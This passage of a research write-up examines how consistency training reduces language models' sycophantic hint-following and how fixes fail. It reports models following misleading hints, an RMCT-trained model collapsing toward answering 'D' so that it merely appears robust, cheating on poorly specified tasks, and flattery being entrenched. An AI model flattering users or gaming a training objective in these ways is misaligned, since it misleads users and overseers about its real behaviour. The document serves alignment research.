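When the hint came before the answer options, the original Llama followed 66 per cent of the correct hints and 57 per cent of the wrong ones. After ACT, those rates fell to 18 and 15 per cent. The other methods had similar results on both models. Training reduced how often the models followed correct hints at least about as much as it did for wrong ones. The drop for correct hints ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints.

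A second comparison pooled six wordings and four positions. When the researchers planned their tests of modified BCT, they defined a selective fix as one that reduced harmful following by at least five points and helpful following by no more than half as much. None of the eight combinations of method and model met this standard. In seven of them, helpful following fell by 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as harmful following. In the eighth, BCT on Llama, the ratio was 3.55 because BCT barely reduced harmful following. The original models followed correct hints more often than misleading ones, so helpful following had further to fall. On the log-odds scale, which allows for this, the seven ratios still lay between 0.97 and 1.49.

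RMCT on Gemma comes closest to an exception. On the questions used for the direct comparison, the trained model still followed 11 per cent of correct hints and only 4 per cent of wrong ones. That gap is wider in log-odds than it was before training, although the model lost most of the benefit of correct hints.

This happened because a model that ignores hints altogether satisfies all four training objectives. Irpan and colleagues had warned that their models might learn to ignore too much. BCT even penalises some good decisions. In 144 of the 239 cases where a training hint named the correct answer, Gemma had answered differently without the hint, so BCT taught it to reject a correct hint.

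Better training targets did not make BCT reduce harmful following selectively. One variant used an answer key. It kept the model's own answer as the target if that was right, substituted the correct answer if the model was wrong and the hint was right, and dropped the remaining questions. On Gemma, harmful following fell by 22.9 points and helpful following by 24.3, compared with 30.4 and 38.4 for ordinary BCT. A second variant, which shifted the targets towards the hinted answer as if hints were usually right, also weakened both reductions without making the effect selective.

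The standard is demanding for hints like these, because "I believe the answer is B" reads the same whether B is right or wrong. A model can be selective only by using what it knows about the question, and it may know very little about a question it would otherwise get wrong. The failure would be more serious if the trained hint had included a reason the model could check.

### Moving the hint

The researchers next put the same wrong hints at four places in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of harmful following each method removed at each place. A value of 100 would mean wrong hints no longer had any effect.

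| Model and method | Before the question (as in training) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
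| Llama, AttCT | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

ACT and AttCT almost eliminated the effect of a hint in its trained position but barely reduced the effect of a hint at the end. After BCT, a hint at the end misled Llama more easily than before. Only RMCT on Llama kept most of its benefit in every position. Averaging over positions in the earlier table of results had partly hidden this narrow suppression, and two thirds of the table's questions with the trained hint had it somewhere other than at the front.

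Hints near the end are also stronger. The original Gemma followed 49 per cent of wrong hints at the front and 88 per cent at the end, so the fix might fail near the end simply because the hints there are stronger. To check, the researchers compared only combinations of wording and position that the original model had followed at similar rates. ACT on Llama still removed 82 per cent of harmful following when the hint came before the options and 17 per cent when it came after them. Wording mattered much less than position. Before the options, hints in new wording lost about as much influence as hints in the training wording.

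Using hints at all four positions in BCT training made it effective in more parts of the prompt. For misleading hints at the end, the share of influence removed rose from 18 to 93 per cent on Gemma and from −21 to 55 per cent on Llama. For those at the front, however, the share fell from 72 to 38 per cent on Llama. Correct hints also lost more influence on both models, because the broader training taught the models to ignore hints in more places.

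### A preference for the letter D

RMCT's figures for Gemma overstate its resistance to misleading hints. After this training, Gemma answered D to 54 per cent of plain questions. A model that answers D regardless of the hint appears to resist every hint towards A, B or C.

Two further checks exposed the problem. Across the three seeds, the share of D answers on the questions used for the position test was 62, 53 and 42 per cent. The apparent reduction just after the options closely tracked that share, at 65, 54 and 43 per cent. The researchers then counted every wrong answer as following the hint, and left out questions whose correct answer was the letter the model chose most often. With these changes, the reduction for RMCT on Gemma was only 18 per cent just after the options and 10 per cent at the end, less than BCT's 36 and 14. RMCT on Llama passed the same check, with reductions of 63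 and 51 per cent.

The training objective allows this shortcut because if a model always gives the same letter, its rates with and without a hint match, and RMCT has nothing to correct. At five of the seven learning rates tried on Gemma, the model gave one fixed response to at least 95 per cent of questions, and the researchers excluded those runs. The preference for D looks like a milder form of the same collapse.

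### The heads that carry a hint

Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested whether the old mechanism remained by using a circuit from their companion paper, *Many Biases, One Circuit*. The circuit has two kinds of attention head. When the model is about to answer, a reader head attends most strongly to the letter that the hint names. A writer head mostly attends elsewhere, but patching it restores many of the answers that the hint had changed.

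In that paper, the researchers patched heads one at a time, ranked them by how many answers each restored, and then patched the top eight together. In three models with seven to nine billion weights, patching these eight heads restored 69 to 92 per cent of the answers that four kinds of hint had changed. Patching random sets of eight heads restored at most 8 per cent.

The circuit also seems to predate alignment training. When the researchers copied the base model's weights for these heads into an aligned model, hint-following barely changed. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none containing a hint, a base Llama followed hints in chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples.

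The evidence that readers pass the hint to writers is weaker, because the researchers tested this path in only one model, Gemma-2-2B. Patching three readers restored 17 of 76 answers, but only 1 when the writers could not respond to the patch. Patching three random heads from the same layers restored 10, and 3 when the writers could not respond. The writers therefore seem to collect signals from many heads, including some that are not readers.

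In the study of consistency training, the researchers patched the circuit in each trained model with activations from the same question without the hint. This corrected 84 to 91 per cent of Gemma's remaining hint-induced errors and 60 to 81 per cent of Llama's, compared with 82 and 65 per cent in the original models. Patching random heads corrected at most 12 per cent in any model. This suggests that training did not remove the circuit, since most of the remaining errors still depended on it.

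Patching could examine only the remaining errors, most of which came from kinds of hint that the training had not covered. After RMCT, Llama made only five errors on the trained hint. The result shows that the circuit still works, but not what happens to it when the training succeeds.

A layer swap gives some evidence about which layers produce the fix. The researchers copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time, and measured how much of the fix each block reproduced. For ACT and AttCT, either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49 to 73 per cent of the fix, while the layers after the circuit reproduced at most 8 per cent. The shares need not add up to 100 because two blocks can each be enough to correct the same answer. Results for BCT were similar on Gemma, but on Llama the layers after the circuit reproduced 25 per cent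 of the fix. The swap could not test RMCT because that method had also changed weights outside the attention heads.

The attention of Gemma's reader heads fits this account. On questions that ACT or AttCT had fixed, these heads attended to the hint about a fifth less than before training, compared with at most 2 per cent less on questions where the hint still misled the model. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the two methods weaken the hint's signal before it reaches the circuit.

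Such a fix would also weaken the effect of correct hints. In the companion paper, cutting Gemma's attention to a hint to a tenth of its natural strength removed 75 per cent of the hint-following that a wrong hint had added and 76 per cent of the accuracy that a correct hint had added.

### Harmless fine-tuning

The researchers then trained every model for 125 steps on ordinary instructions. The table shows how often each model followed the trained hint to a wrong answer, in per cent:

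| | Original | BCT | ACT | AttCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before | 49.0 | 11.6 | 24.1 | 25.7 | 9.1 |
| Gemma after | 58.9 | 18.5 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 19.9 |
| Llama before | 55.5 | 35.0 | 23.6 | 27.4 | 4.2 |
| Llama after | 69.9 | 49.2 | 43.4 | 42.7 | 19.2 |

The Gemma models lost 19 to 45 per cent of their improvement on the researchers' planned measure, but the original model also drifted in the same direction. After the researchers subtracted that drift, none of the Gemma models showed a relapse larger than the variation between seeds. On Llama, ACT lost 16 per cent of its improvement beyond the drift, with a confidence interval that included zero.

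The choice of scale matters most for RMCT. On Llama, its rate rose by 15.0 points and the original model's by 14.4, which suggests no relapse. But in log-odds, RMCT's rise was 2.8 times the original's, so these results don't establish that its fix lasts. In Gemma, ACT and AttCT also lost all of their modest improvement on the five other kinds of hint. About half of that loss was beyond the original model's drift, though these figures predate a correction to the scoring.

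### Three errors in measurement

At first the researchers scored each answer by comparing the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on as the first output token. Llama often began its answer with "(B", which is a different token that the program did not count. This method gave a different answer from the full written response on 7 per cent of prompts for the original Llama and 20 per cent after BCT. Because the error was larger in the trained model, it did not cancel out in the comparison. With this method, BCT seemed to make Llama more vulnerable to new kinds of hint, but the effect disappeared when the researchers scored the full answers.

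All four methods trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that sit beside the original ones. The next error came from merging these adapters into the original weights for convenience, because merging rounds the result and can erase a small change. The researchers had decided that merged and separate versions must agree on 99 per cent of answers and differ by at most two points on each main rate, but only 3 of 51 models did. In the Gemma model trained with RMCT, merging added 5.9 points to the rate of following new kinds of hint, which hid part of the method's effect. The researchers repeated their main analyses with separate adapters.

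Prompts with worked examples caused the last error. The models often answered every example, and the scoring program took the first letter as the answer to the test question. Correcting this lowered the original Gemma's rate on the five other kinds of hint from 59.6 to 54.6 per cent. The trained models' rates changed less, so the uncorrected scores would have exaggerated every method's improvement on Gemma.

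### Did the methods learn different solutions?

Gupta, Zhang and Jin argue that all four methods turn down the same existing circuit. Two earlier papers had found differences between them.

Irpan and colleagues concluded that BCT and ACT learn "mechanistically different solutions". While training Gemma 3 4B with each method, they also tracked the other method's loss. BCT pushed the activations with and without a hint further apart, and ACT barely reduced BCT's loss.

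Gautam and colleagues compared the average change that each method made to the same model's activations:

Δ = mean(h_trained − h_original)

The changes from ACT, AttCT and a related method pointed in similar directions. BCT's change was unrelated to theirs at the outputs of the attention heads and the other blocks, and pointed partly the opposite way in deeper layers. All the methods still worked through the running sum of activations in the middle layers. For the three similar methods, patching the activations of a single middle layer into the original model recovered 78 per cent of the gain in accuracy.

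The earlier papers' findings are compatible with a shared circuit because they concern how the methods change a model, while the patching results concern the route of the errors that remain. For example, one method could weaken the hint's signal in layer 5, and another could add an opposing signal in layer 10. The two changes to the activations would point in different directions. But whenever either method failed, the hint would still reach the answer through the same heads, and patching those heads would correct the error.

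The training curves are weaker evidence than the comparison of directions, since fine-tuning can move activations for reasons unrelated to hints. Gautam and colleagues controlled for this with a model given generic instruction training, but they say they have not established a complete causal mechanism. None of the three papers took both kinds of measurement on the same trained models. The layer swap on Llama is also consistent with a real difference, since more of BCT's fix came from the layers after the circuit.

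BCT and ACT aren't interchangeable outside this task. Irpan and colleagues found that jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time after BCT and 38.1 per cent after ACT.

### When the model's own answers are faulty

Consistency training copies whatever the model does on the plain prompt, so it can spread a fault the model already has. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods on 108 model organisms. ACT and BCT reduced cheating on poorly specified tasks by 55 and 49 percentage points, and broad misalignment by about 17 points each. But ACT increased flattery by 18.8 points on average, with increases in 18 of 20 runs. BCT increased it by 10.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

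These results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because the starting models differed. Irpan and colleagues' models usually gave sound answers when the prompt contained no hint. Africa and Mani had first trained their models to flatter, so the answers used as targets often contained flattery. In Llama models, consistency training raised flattery by 19.8 points in the base versions and had almost no net effect in the instruction-tuned versions. Consistency training may therefore be most dangerous when developers apply it before other alignment training.

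### Predictions and limits

Gupta, Zhang and Jin scored 27 outcomes against their written predictions, and 14 matched. The two most important successes were the predictions that every method would make the models follow correct hints less often, and that the circuit would still carry Llama's remaining errors. Some other predictions failed because of one method. For example, they predicted that every fix would fade sharply after the options, but RMCT on Llama contradicted this. The clearest failure was on Gemma, where they expected ACT and AttCT to cut the reader heads' attention to the trained hint by at least 30 per cent, but it fell by 11 to 14 per cent.

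Counting successful predictions gives narrow and decisive results equal weight. One prediction held because BCT lowered Llama's rate of following new hints by 0.05 percentage points, far less than the margin of error. The direct comparison of correct and wrong hints on the same questions was not among the predictions, and the researchers label it exploratory. They had also noticed the effect of position on Gemma before predicting it for Llama, so only the Llama result is a fresh test.

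Both models are small by current standards, and the patching and layer swaps on Llama used one seed per method. The researchers also kept each method's usual settings, which differ in the number of updates and in which weights are trained, so the methods' ranking may partly reflect those differences.

The tests were also limited to single-letter answers, which can't reveal whether a model's explanation hides a hint's influence, the problem that RMCT was designed to avoid. The circuit matters much less in free text. In the companion paper, patching it restored 16 per cent of the free-form answers that flattery had changed in Gemma and 7 per cent in Llama, where patching random heads did almost as well. When one model in that paper reasoned in writing before answering, its hint-following fell from 84 to 10 per cent on arithmetic and from 92 to 64 per cent on knowledge questions.

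The loss of correct hints has some support in larger reasoning models. Gupta, Zhang and Jin cite work by Tang and Khanna, who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models towards a target equivalent to BCT's. Those models became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the correct answer.
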